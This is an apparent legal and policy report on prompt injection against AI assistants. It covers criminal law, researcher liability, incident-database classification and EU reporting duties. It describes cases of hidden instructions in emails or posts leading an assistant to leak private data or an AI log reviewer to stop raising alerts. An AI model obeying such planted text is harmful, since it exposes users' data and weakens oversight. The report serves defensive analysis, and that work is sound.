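Access is the most doubtful element of the case against the stranger under the first offence. The defence would argue that the user accessed the inbox. The prosecution would argue that the stranger accessed it through the user's assistant, or caused the access and is equally responsible under § 2(b). The rule of lenity favours the defence.

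Authorisation is easier to assess. Anyone may send mail to the user's address, so the stranger was allowed to deliver a message. In the union case, the court rejected the separate claims of unauthorised access partly because nobody had shown that the union lacked permission to email the company. But permission to send a message to an inbox doesn't include permission to read the other messages there, which were off limits to the stranger, like the contents of Folder X.

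There is little doubt about the stranger's intent, because the note contained instructions to produce an image address that pointed to the stranger's own server, with a blank for private data. At a hearing in the Amazon case, one of the judges asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a report on Stockopedia. A court wouldn't need to answer that question here, because a person wrote the note.

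The stranger also obtained information, since the data arrived in the server's log. If the data included a login code that the stranger planned to use for theft, the maximum sentence would rise from one year to five. Using the code to enter another account would be ordinary unauthorised access, and it would be clear who did it, so a prosecutor might well build the case around that access.

The damage offence doesn't fit the leak. The stranger did transmit something, and an instruction to summarise the inbox and add an image is a "command" in the everyday sense. But the user's emails are still there, and courts have repeatedly held that disclosing information isn't damage. Albert and colleagues suggest that the cost of responding to a leak might be enough under (a)(5)(C), which they read as requiring "damage or loss", but the statute requires both damage and loss.

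If the note had told the assistant to delete the inbox, the damage offence would fit well, and nobody would have to decide who accessed what. The CFAA therefore applies more clearly to an injection that destroys data than to one that steals it, as does the European Union's product liability directive.

An intruder who types an instruction into a login form to stop the AI log reviewer from raising alerts sends the text directly to the victim's system, with the aim of making it less reliable. That comes close to the appeals court's description of a transmission that weakens a sound system, though a defence lawyer would presumably argue that a log reviewer that obeys intruders was never sound. The offence less clearly covers the summary that omits the bank's fraud warning, because the bank's email remains undamaged in the inbox.

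The victim of a CFAA offence can also sue the offender if the case involves one of the listed harms, such as losses of $5,000 in a year. She generally has two years to sue. She can't use the CFAA to sue the developer for designing the assistant carelessly, because the Act excludes claims for negligent software design.

### British and European law

Khanna's gap is much smaller under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, securing access includes having data copied, moved or output from the computer that holds it. The stranger caused a computer to process an email, intended it to output the user's private data, and knew she hadn't agreed to that. Section 1 doesn't require the stranger to enter the inbox personally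 or the attempt to succeed, so sending the email could be an offence even if the model ignored the note.

Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair, or is reckless about impairing, the operation of a computer or program or the reliability of data. The word "reliability" fits the silenced log reviewer better than the American definition of damage does, and arguably fits the altered summary too. But section 1 covers data "held in" a computer, so applying it to a jailbreak that makes a model write something new is no easier than applying the CFAA.

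The European Union's Directive 2013/40 sets minimum standards for member states' criminal law. Article 3 requires them to punish intentional access to an information system "without right" if the offender infringes a security measure, at least when the case isn't minor. In the email leak, if the assistant had a filter against injections, a prosecutor could argue that the stranger infringed it. If the developer let the assistant read everything and load images from anywhere, there may have been no security measure to infringe, so the developer's carelessness could make the same email less clearly criminal.

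The directive's rules on interference apply even if no security measure was breached. Article 5 covers deleting, damaging, altering or suppressing data, so it would apply to an injection that empties an inbox. Article 6 covers intercepting non-public transmissions by technical means, which fits the email leak poorly because the stranger created a new transmission instead of listening in on an existing one. Member states can go further than the directive, so whether the leak is a crime may vary by country.

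### Fraud, wiretapping and the 2026 executive order

Besides the CFAA, American prosecutors can use the wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception using electronic communications. Forcepoint found a web page containing a complete PayPal transaction for agents to carry out, which is a natural candidate for this charge because it was meant to take money. The charge fits the email leak less well if the stranger takes only private messages, because a court may not regard those as property. A defence lawyer could also question whether anyone was deceived if only software read the false instruction.

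Wiretap law seems a weaker option. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026) describes lawsuits against AI vendors, including Google, whose systems handled customers' calls. The suits were brought under a 1967 California statute that makes third parties liable for intercepting communications or learning their contents without everyone's consent. The stranger also learned the contents of private messages without consent, but took them from an inbox after delivery, and wiretap laws mainly cover messages in transit.

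Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the US Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the laws on wire fraud and identity fraud against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), specifically includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for an unlawful purpose.

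That phrase could describe the stranger, who employed the victim's agent to get her data, but it covers only access that is already unlawful. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes that the order creates no new offences, so it may encourage prosecutors to bring a prompt injection case without making it easier to win. The legal questions are different when a developer's own agent breaks into a computer. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks the CFAA's recklessness offence could apply if the developer had deliberately disabled safeguards.

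In 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical and alleged that Pathway had used prompt injection against it. The suit was civil, and an allegation doesn't establish what the CFAA covers.

### The risk to researchers

A researcher who tests an assistant for prompt injection may type the same text as a thief. Good motives are not a defence to the first offence, because the CFAA requires only that the person intended the unauthorised access. Albert and colleagues therefore think a well-meaning researcher who had no permission to use a system would be as liable as anyone else.

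In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. A later administration can withdraw this policy because it isn't a law, and companies can still bring civil suits. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The newspaper was gathering evidence for a lawsuit, but a researcher looking for flaws could face the same accusation.

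*Van Buren* gives researchers some protection. Researchers with ordinary accounts can't be convicted merely for using them in a way the company dislikes, as long as they never obtain anything from a closed area. The Supreme Court also read "damage" and "loss" to mean technological harms such as corrupted files, which should make it harder for a company to sue over mere embarrassment. But it is unclear whether a model's system prompt is a closed area, and whether a company's terms can make an area closed. OpenAI's terms prohibit unsolicited safety testing.

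A researcher's legal risk depends largely on how they run the test. If they send the stranger's email to their own test inbox of invented messages, they obtain nobody else's data, but if they send it to a real customer to prove that the attack works, they have done what the thief did. A bug bounty programme can remove much of the remaining doubt by giving permission in advance, if the researcher follows its rules.

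In March 2024, 23 AI experts published a paper calling for legal and technical protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and more than 350 others signed an open letter in support. Albert and colleagues also want such protection, preferably through an amendment to the CFAA, because a company can change a voluntary promise. Their case is strong because outside researchers found both EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw, which the vendors then fixed. A law that deters such researchers, but leaves it uncertain whether a stranger who plants the text is guilty, discourages people who help fix flaws more than people who exploit them.

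## How incident databases classify the same event

Flaws like EchoLeak are awkward for maintainers of AI incident databases because researchers have shown that data could leak, but criminals may never have used the flaws to steal any. The email leak has a victim, so most databases would accept it, though under different headings.

### Incidents, issues and hazards

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which supplied the cases for the CSET study, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives examples of reports that don't meet this definition. In one, researchers had found that slight changes to a street sign could fool a machine-learning system. The database's editors classify this as an "issue" rather than an incident because nobody had exploited the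 vulnerability. Issues are alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

By this rule, the email leak is an incident, while a researcher who extracts invented messages from a test inbox has found an issue. The editors don't seem to apply the rule strictly, since Hoffmann found that most attacks in the database were experiments that did no real-world harm. They have some room to count a convincing demonstration as "near harm."

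The word "alleged" also matters because, according to McGregor and colleagues, most decisions depend on whether somebody alleges that an event meets the criteria. The user in the email case may well not notice the leak, so it would probably never reach the database.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), a specification from a European standards body, reproduces the OECD's definitions. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

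- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a demonstrated flaw that harmed nobody is a hazard. The email leak is an incident if it violates the user's privacy rights or if the stranger uses the login code to steal from her. The OECD's definition doesn't require an attacker, so a case where a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice by mistake belongs in the same collection.

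MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AIID and doesn't collect its own. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a language model reads the AIID's reports, assigns each incident to a category, scores its severity across ten types of harm and lists possible causes. An attack on an AI system belongs in the domain "Privacy & security", which has one subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks and another for leaks of sensitive information. The email leak fits both subdomains. An attack that someone carries out with the help of an AI system belongs in the domain "Malicious actors & misuse".

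The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives results for 988 incidents. The model put 76 under privacy and security and 283 under malicious actors. Of those 283, it classed 193 as fraud, scams or targeted manipulation and 84 as disinformation, surveillance or influence at scale. If each incident has only one subdomain, as the totals suggest, that leaves six for the subdomain that covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Someone who looked up "cyberattacks" in this scheme would find at most six incidents and would miss the attacks on AI systems, which are under privacy and security.

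### Flaws, exercises and breaches

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit ARVA, collects flaws as well as events, so an entry doesn't need a victim. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) cites AVID entries about a malicious software component and about a malware detector that attackers could bypass. AVID also accepts ethical problems that involve no attacker, so "vulnerability" has a wider meaning there than in the CVE register.

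MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes case studies. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a research centre at MITRE, describes them as based on real attacks or on realistic red-teaming exercises. Each case study has a label showing which kind it is.

One of them closely resembles the email leak. The security firm PromptArmor showed that a stranger could steal private data from Slack AI, an assistant built into the workplace chat program Slack. The attacker posts an instruction in a public channel, and Slack AI stores it with other searchable material. When a victim later asks a question, the assistant retrieves the post and follows the instruction. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a page in an online copy of ATLAS, labels the case "Exercise".

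In another case study, researchers at the security firm Zenity built a customer-service agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelling it on one that the consultancy McKinsey had built. The agent monitored an email inbox for customer messages, and the researchers used injections to extract the organisation's data. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio* also labels this case "Exercise". Neither page links to a CVE number, so anyone counting CVE records to measure prompt injection could miss both.

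Security teams can already record breaches using VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which doesn't need a special category for AI. The telecoms company Verizon uses it for its annual breach reports. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a VERIS record covers whose actions affected an asset, what they did, which asset it was and how it was affected. The VERIS data format also has a field that marks each event as confirmed, suspected, a near miss or a false positive. Queensland's government uses VERIS too, and its *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* counts an incident as confirmed if the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset was harmed.

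Most of the email leak is easy to record this way. The actor is an outsider, the asset is the user's mail, and the loss is of confidentiality. The action is harder to classify. VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines hacking as an intentional attempt to access or harm information assets without authorisation, or beyond it, "by circumventing or thwarting logical security mechanisms", and includes SQL injection as an example. Insurers and prosecutors also struggle with whether the stranger thwarted any such mechanism. But a security team can leave that question open, because the leak is a confirmed incident however the team classifies the action.

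A researcher who attacks only a test inbox hasn't compromised anyone's information, so there is probably nothing to record under VERIS. "Near miss" seems to fit better when a real stranger sends an attack email and the model ignores it.

### The case for a separate AI security record

Bieringer and colleagues, who come from companies, universities, non-profits and Germany's federal cybersecurity office, argue that none of this gives defenders what they need. Their paper, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (revised in 2026), proposes a separate scheme for AI security incidents.

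An article on the OECD's website by some of their collaborators, *When it comes to AI incidents*, uses the example of a facial-recognition camera to explain why. The camera may fail to recognise people with certain features, or people may alter their features so that a home security camera doesn't see them. Both are failures, but in the second case defenders also need to know how easily other people could copy the trick, how many already know it and which other products share the component. Warning everyone does little harm if attackers already know about a flaw, but if few people know, it may be better to keep it secret until the maker has fixed it. The OECD's reporting framework doesn't collect this information.

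The same article sorts six AIID entries into accidents and security incidents, with no separate category for misuse. It classifies the campaign to attach antisemitic pictures to "Jewish baby stroller" searches as a security incident, whereas Hoffmann classified it as misuse.

Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to at least one of the four harms in the OECD's definition. This is narrower than both the usual security definition, which requires only the effect on the system, and the OECD's, which requires only the harm. If the stranger obtained only a shop's newsletter, a security team could still record a confirmed breach, but not an AI security incident. A leak of the user's medical letters would probably count as one because it would violate her privacy rights.

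The definition doesn't require intent. Bieringer and colleagues define integrity as "accuracy and completeness", following an international standard. A medical chatbot that gives a wrong answer by accident arguably lacks accuracy, and if the answer injures someone, both conditions hold without any attacker. Bieringer and colleagues exclude such cases through a field on the report form, which asks for evidence that somebody deliberately targeted the system's security. Intent is therefore a third condition in practice, and adding it would make the definition clearer.

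The proposal's most useful feature is its separate records for vulnerabilities and incidents. A vulnerability record describes the product, including the model and its version, the intended use, the origin of its data and code, the system prompt and the method of attack. An incident record describes what happened, including who had access to what, which defences were in place, what the attacker intended, what harm resulted and whether other systems could suffer the same attack.

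An incident record can link to any number of vulnerability records, and vice versa. If the stranger's email worked on 300 users of the same assistant, there could be 300 incident records and one vulnerability record. A single leak could also link to two vulnerabilities, one for loading images without restriction and one for the model following strangers' instructions. Thacker and Miessler could then each enter the flaw they consider important. For a demonstration that harmed nobody, the researcher would file only a vulnerability record. That seems better than calling the demonstration an issue or a hazard, because the record describes the flaw in detail without suggesting that anyone was harmed.

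The scheme doesn't yet cover AI agents, so it excludes the version of the email case in which the assistant mails the summary to the stranger, and arguably many of the most serious injections. In early 2026, Bieringer and colleagues began collecting comments from another 20 experts for an extension to agents. Early readers found the form bureaucratic because it asks for details that the reporter may not know or a company may not want to share. Bieringer and colleagues reply that people can leave fields out, but haven't settled which should be mandatory.

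### Whether people fill in the form the same way

A classification scheme is of little use if two people apply it differently. Two members of Bieringer's team first tried the scheme on 16 incidents, and the team revised the questions afterwards. Three members then separately used the revised version to tag five incidents from existing databases.

The coders could write their own tags, so the researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which compares two sets of tags A and B:

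J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The agreement index is the number of tags two coders share, divided by the number of different tags they used between them. If they used seven different tags in total and shared five, they would score 5/7, or about 0.71. Across the five incidents, the index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71, which Bieringer and colleagues consider good agreement.

The test was small, and all three coders had helped develop the scheme, so people new to it would probably agree less. The three coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Harm is half of the definition of an AI security incident, so coders who disagree about whether an event did one of the listed harms may also disagree about whether it is an incident at all.

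Bieringer and colleagues also had ChatGPT fill in the form for incidents from the AIID. Its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55, and the researchers concluded that language models should only assist people with this work. They don't report the number of incidents or the version of ChatGPT, so the result may not hold for current models.

MIT uses a language model for all of its classification and is more optimistic. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its classifier agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and says an article with the evidence will follow. The two results don't necessarily conflict. MIT's model chooses from a fixed list of categories, which is easier than writing open tags, and its developers have repeatedly corrected it after spot checks. MIT still warns that some classifications will be wrong and that the AIID's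 reliance on voluntary reports biases the sample.

### What ETSI has published

In March 2026, ETSI published parts of its standard for reporting AI incidents. Those parts mostly follow the OECD, although Bieringer and colleagues write that ETSI has adopted their scheme as the basis of the standard.

Part 1 describes a shared directory where organisations can find each other's databases and report formats. Its design follows the decentralised vulnerability system that Luxembourg's CIRCL supports. ETSI also acknowledges in Part 1 that people working on AI safety need different information about incidents than people working on AI security do.

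The report form in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) has 30 fields. Eight are mandatory, and none of the 30 is for a vulnerability. The reporter must state how the AI system relates to the incident, and the choices include "direct cause", "contributing factor", "human error" and "overreliance and intentional misuse". An attack by an outsider isn't on the list, though the reporter can write it in. Someone who reports a harmless demonstration can give its severity as "hazard" but must still choose a type of harm.

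Neither part cites the work of Bieringer and colleagues in its numbered references. Their scheme most likely belongs in Part 3, which both documents announce as "Security Container". In June 2026, ETSI's page for the responsible committee, *TC SAI*, listed Parts 1 and 2 among its recent documents but not Part 3. Until ETSI publishes Part 3, a company that follows the standard can report the email leak without identifying the flaw that allowed it.

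According to NIST, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC are turning the OECD framework into a draft standard that sets out the minimum information needed to describe an AI incident. The same omission could carry over into that standard.

### Two schemes that combine safety and security

Some companies want a single scheme that covers both attacks and harmful content, because attackers often use attacks to produce harmful content. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at the network equipment maker Cisco. The scheme has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 more detailed variants, along with 25 categories of harmful content.

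Direct and indirect prompt injection are separate techniques under the objective "Goal Hijacking". Jailbreaking has its own objective, as does using an AI system for fraud or spam. Data theft comes under "Data Privacy Violations". The email leak therefore needs at least two codes, AITech-1.2 for indirect injection and AITech-8.2 for the data loss. This fits Thacker's view, since the route and the result get separate codes. But the codes describe methods of attack, so an attack gets the same codes whether a criminal used it to rob 300 people or a researcher tested it on one empty account.

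The report's codes are also inconsistent. The main text uses AITech-1.3 for injection that involves several agents, while the appendix uses it for "Goal Manipulation". Similarly, OB-002 is the objective of stealing data in the main text but jailbreaking in the appendix. Two security teams could both follow the report and record the same attack under different codes. Chang, Saade and colleagues also compare their framework with four alternatives on seven points and give it full marks on all seven, but this is a company's opinion of its own work.

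The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project with no stated link to the insurer Coalition, wrote its scheme for the people who respond when something goes wrong. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) divides AI security incidents into five groups:

- Data incidents, such as poisoned training data or leaks of sensitive information
- Model incidents, such as theft of a model
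- Deployment incidents, which include direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking
- Infrastructure incidents, such as someone gaining administrator access
- User interaction incidents, such as using an AI system to write phishing emails or malware

The groups are based partly on how an attack happens and partly on what it affects, so the email leak is both a deployment incident, because of the injection, and a data incident, because of the leak. This overlap is a problem for anyone who wants to count incidents, but it is fairly harmless for a response team. The team needs to stop the assistant from retrieving the stranger's email and also find out whose data left, and having two labels may help it remember to do both.

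The Coalition for Secure AI also uses "security" very broadly, including regional or cultural bias in a model's output, which may involve no attack. Another of its deployment incident types is "Rogue Agentic AI", and its example is an agent that closes a curtain after the user says a harmless "thanks". This closely resembles the calendar attack on Google Assistant, in which the user's thanks also triggered the action. A responder who didn't find the planted text could easily mistake an injection for a rogue agent.

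### Three events under ten schemes

The table below applies each scheme to the email leak and to two real entries. The real entries are the Slack AI demonstration from ATLAS and the AIID's entry about aixbt, the trading agent that lost cryptocurrency after someone allegedly entered fraudulent prompts through its dashboard. An "(i)" marks a classification inferred from the scheme's definitions. The two unmarked cells give the actual classification.

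| Scheme | Email leak | Slack AI demonstration | aixbt transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident, if somebody reports it (i) | Issue, or incident if editors see a near harm (i) | Incident |
| MIT tracker | Privacy and security (i) | Privacy and security, if the AIID lists it as an incident (i) | Fraud, or an attack on an AI system (i) |
| OECD monitor | Incident, if it violates privacy rights (i) | Hazard (i) | Incident, harm to property (i) |
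| AVID | Vulnerability in the assistant (i) | Vulnerability (i) | Vulnerability, if someone identifies the flaw (i) |
| ATLAS | Case study of a real attack (i) | Case study, "Exercise" | Case study of a real attack (i) |
| VERIS | Confirmed incident, loss of confidentiality (i) | No incident (i) | Confirmed incident, loss of integrity (i) |
| Bieringer and colleagues | AI security incident, if it violates privacy rights, with one or two linked vulnerabilities (i) | Vulnerability record only (i) | AI security incident, harm to property (i) |
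| ETSI, Part 2 | "Incident", harm to fundamental rights (i) | "Hazard" (i) | "Incident", economic harm (i) |
| Cisco | Indirect injection and data exfiltration (i) | Indirect injection and data exfiltration (i) | Direct injection and unauthorised access (i) |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Deployment and data incident (i) | The same two types, if a team treats it as an incident (i) | Deployment and infrastructure incident (i) |

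The schemes differ most over the Slack demonstration, which could be an issue, a hazard, a vulnerability, an exercise or nothing at all. There is least disagreement about aixbt because someone lost money, although the flaw may lie in the dashboard's login rather than the model. VERIS and the OECD's definition allow people to record the loss before anyone has settled this, but Cisco's codes require a view about how the attack worked.

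### Why the counts cannot be added or compared

Bieringer and colleagues counted the entries in nine collections in July 2026. They noted whether each collection covers ethical problems, ordinary security, the security of AI systems, and attacks that use AI.

| Collection | Entries | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | Over 16,600 | All four |
| Huntr, a platform for reporting flaws | Over 2,300 | Ordinary security |
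| AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Security of AI systems |
| AVID | Over 1,500 | All four |
| AIID | Over 1,500 | All four |
| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | 200 | Attacks that use AI |
| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | 136 | All four |
| Anonymous reports collected by Grosse and colleagues | 32 | All except attacks that use AI |
| ATLAS case studies | 31 | All four |

These numbers add up to more than 24,000, but the total isn't meaningful because it combines flaws with events and biased software with burglary, and counts some events twice. For example, the article on the OECD's website links to both the AIID and the OECD monitor for a fraud in China in which criminals allegedly used face-swapping software to get past facial recognition.

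Databases also differ in what they count as one entry. The AIID calls an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. If 300 people lost data because of the stranger's email, the AIID's editors could record one incident and 299 variants, while a company that used VERIS might record a single breach affecting 300 people.

Even the count for one collection can be unreliable. When MITRE accepted a case study from the security company Trend Micro, the company put the ATLAS total at 31. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 for November 2025. Bieringer and colleagues made their count eight months later, so their figure looks out of date. Vectra AI calls all 42 "real-world case studies", although they include exercises, and attributes the rapid growth of ATLAS to the evolution of threats. But part of that growth came from deliberate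 efforts to expand the catalogue. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reports that one of its projects contributed more than 20 case studies and more than 45 techniques.

Security companies' figures count different things. IBM, which studies the cost of data breaches, counts organisations. In its 2026 findings, roughly one in five reported an attack on AI models or applications, and prompt injection was among the most expensive types. Anthropic counted attackers. Its study with Verizon covered 793 threat actors, and the median actor used AI for 15 of the techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking methods, according to Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) presents this research as a study of how attackers use AI as a weapon, whereas IBM's figure covers attacks on AI systems. Neither figure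 can confirm or contradict the other, also because one organisation can suffer many attacks and one attacker can strike many organisations.

Headlines can misreport a broader figure as a count of AI attacks. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting software flaws, which overtook stolen passwords for the first time. The same sentence mentions that AI is speeding up attacks, but the 31% includes flaws that attackers found and exploited without AI. Yet a headline from Thailand's computer emergency team, in ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), presents it as the share of breaches that involved AI-assisted attacks. Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026)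 makes a similar change. A reader who saw either headline beside IBM's one in five might conclude that attacks on AI systems were growing quickly, but only IBM's figure measures such attacks.

A meaningful count would have to define the AI system's role, what is being counted and what proof is required. For example, someone could count the products from which an outsider has stolen real users' data through indirect injection, separately from those where researchers have only demonstrated the theft. The linked records that Bieringer and colleagues propose would make this fairly easy, because a vulnerability with no linked incident would belong in the second group. The results would still depend on victims noticing and reporting the theft.

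## Which reporting duties an injection triggers

Incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, but reporting laws require certain organisations to inform a particular authority by a deadline. Most of these duties depend on what was lost and who lost it. A hospital that loses patient records has much the same duties whether someone obtained them through prompt injection of its email assistant or by guessing a password, so it can usually work out what it must report without deciding whether prompt injection is a cyber attack.

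Suppose a hospital has bought an email assistant that can send mail. A stranger's email contains a note addressed to AI systems, and when an administrator asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant also forwards the stranger a spreadsheet with the names and diagnoses of 600 patients. In another version, the assistant ignores the note and nothing leaves the hospital.

### Personal data and essential services in Europe

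Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads, even accidentally, to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other things. Article 33 makes the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, responsible for reporting it. Here the controller is the hospital, which must notify the national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, as it probably is with diagnoses, the hospital must also tell the patients without undue delay.

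If the developer handles the mail on the hospital's behalf, it must tell the hospital but doesn't have to notify the authority. When a consumer uses an email assistant at home, the developer may well be the controller itself, and it would then have to notify the authority.

The hospital could argue that no "breach of security" occurred, because the assistant used permissions it was supposed to have. That argument would probably fail, because the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, lists an email sent to the wrong people by mistake among its examples of breaches.

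The NIS2 directive, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of important services, covers most medium-sized and large healthcare providers. It works through national laws, so details vary. Under Article 23, the hospital must report a "significant" incident, meaning one that has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the hospital, or considerable material or non-material damage to other people. A leak of 600 diagnoses probably qualifies. The hospital sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. It sends these to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another authority the country has chosen.

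The hospital must say in its early warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. The duty to report therefore does not depend on the cause.

The failed attempt seems to fall under NIS2's separate definition of a "near miss", an event that could have compromised data or services but didn't. Reporting near misses is voluntary, even though the words "could cause" might seem to cover them.

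### Exploited vulnerabilities

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), puts a reporting duty on the product's maker. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market.

The maker must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security. Under the definition in *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, a vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that someone malicious has used it against a system without the owner's permission. Under Article 14(5), an incident is severe if it harms, or is capable of harming, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it could lead to someone running malicious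 code in the product or on a user's systems. Whether an English sentence is "malicious code" is debatable, but the hospital case is severe either way because it involved the loss of sensitive data.

According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a developer that learns of either event has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. The developer files both through a single online platform, which sends them to the CSIRT in the country where the developer has its main EU establishment and normally to ENISA at the same time. The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the full notification. For an exploited vulnerability, it is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available.

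That last deadline works for the hospital's assistant, because the developer can require approval for outgoing mail and then write its report. It works poorly for Thacker's log reviewer, because if nobody can stop intruders from silencing it, the developer could say that no corrective measure exists and that the 14 days have not begun. A regulator could reply that better training or a filter counts as a mitigating measure, even if it only makes attacks less likely to succeed.

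The duty also depends on how the customer gets the software. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Commission's July 2026 guidance covers apps and browser extensions that users install, but generally excludes web applications that they open only in a browser. If an installed app relies on processing on the developer's own servers, that processing counts as part of the product. The developer could therefore have to report the hospital leak if the administrator used a phone app, but not if she used the same assistant through a website that supports no installed product, even though the patients' loss is the same.

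This is the only European duty whose main trigger includes an attacker's malice. If an assistant forwards the spreadsheet because of a simple malfunction, there is no actively exploited vulnerability, though the developer might still have to report a severe incident. Good-faith research doesn't count as exploitation either. The European Commission's FAQ gives the example of an unpatched flaw that ethical hackers disclose through a bug bounty programme, with no evidence of malicious exploitation. The maker may report that flaw but doesn't have to. Reporting EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw would also have been voluntary, based on the published evidence.

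The reporting duty also applies only once the maker learns of the exploitation. It might hear from a customer, read a security firm's report or notice the exploitation through its own monitoring, but the Commission says the duty doesn't oblige makers to do that monitoring.

### One technique, many products

Suppose criminals find a prompt that makes 30 different email assistants forward private files, and they use it against customers of one of them. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a product, so the technique itself isn't one. But all 30 assistants could have such a flaw, and several might run on the same model.

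According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's guidance, a maker must report a flaw that originates in someone else's component only if an attacker has exploited it in the maker's own product. The developer of the assistant that the criminals attacked would therefore have to report, and the other 29 would not. The Commission's earlier answers might suggest a broader duty, since they gave only the example of a component flaw that nobody could exploit in the finished product.

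The rule sensibly avoids 29 nearly identical reports, but the authorities may not learn which other products are exposed. The other developers could warn the authorities voluntarily, although ENISA said in October 2026 that its platform did not yet accept voluntary reports.

The model's maker might also have to report. The Commission says the maker of a component must report an exploited flaw in it if the component was itself placed on the market. A company that sells a model for customers to install could meet that condition. A company that runs the model on its own servers and charges for access looks more like a provider of a remote service. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that such software regularly falls outside the Act, so the company best able to see the same injected text working on many products may not have to report it.

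The disagreement between Thacker and Miessler over what to call the vulnerability affects what developers must report. If the flaw is that an assistant forwards files without approval, each product has its own flaw, which its developer must report when someone exploits it. If the flaw is the model's failure to distinguish instructions from data, a developer could argue that it has only one vulnerability, however many attacks use it. ENISA requires one notification per exploited vulnerability, and developers don't have to report a vulnerability if they knew before 11 September 2026 that someone was exploiting it. A developer that had seen one malicious injection succeed in 2025 could then claim that it never has to report another.

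A regulator should reject that claim because it would defeat the purpose of the duty. It would be better to identify the vulnerability by the specific failure that let the attacker succeed, as Thacker recommends for bug reports. A new route for data to leave would then count as a new vulnerability, but a change of wording would not.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Providers normally have 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws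 protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A failed injection does not meet this definition. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes serious incidents more broadly, as those in which a system causes "or may cause" certain harms.

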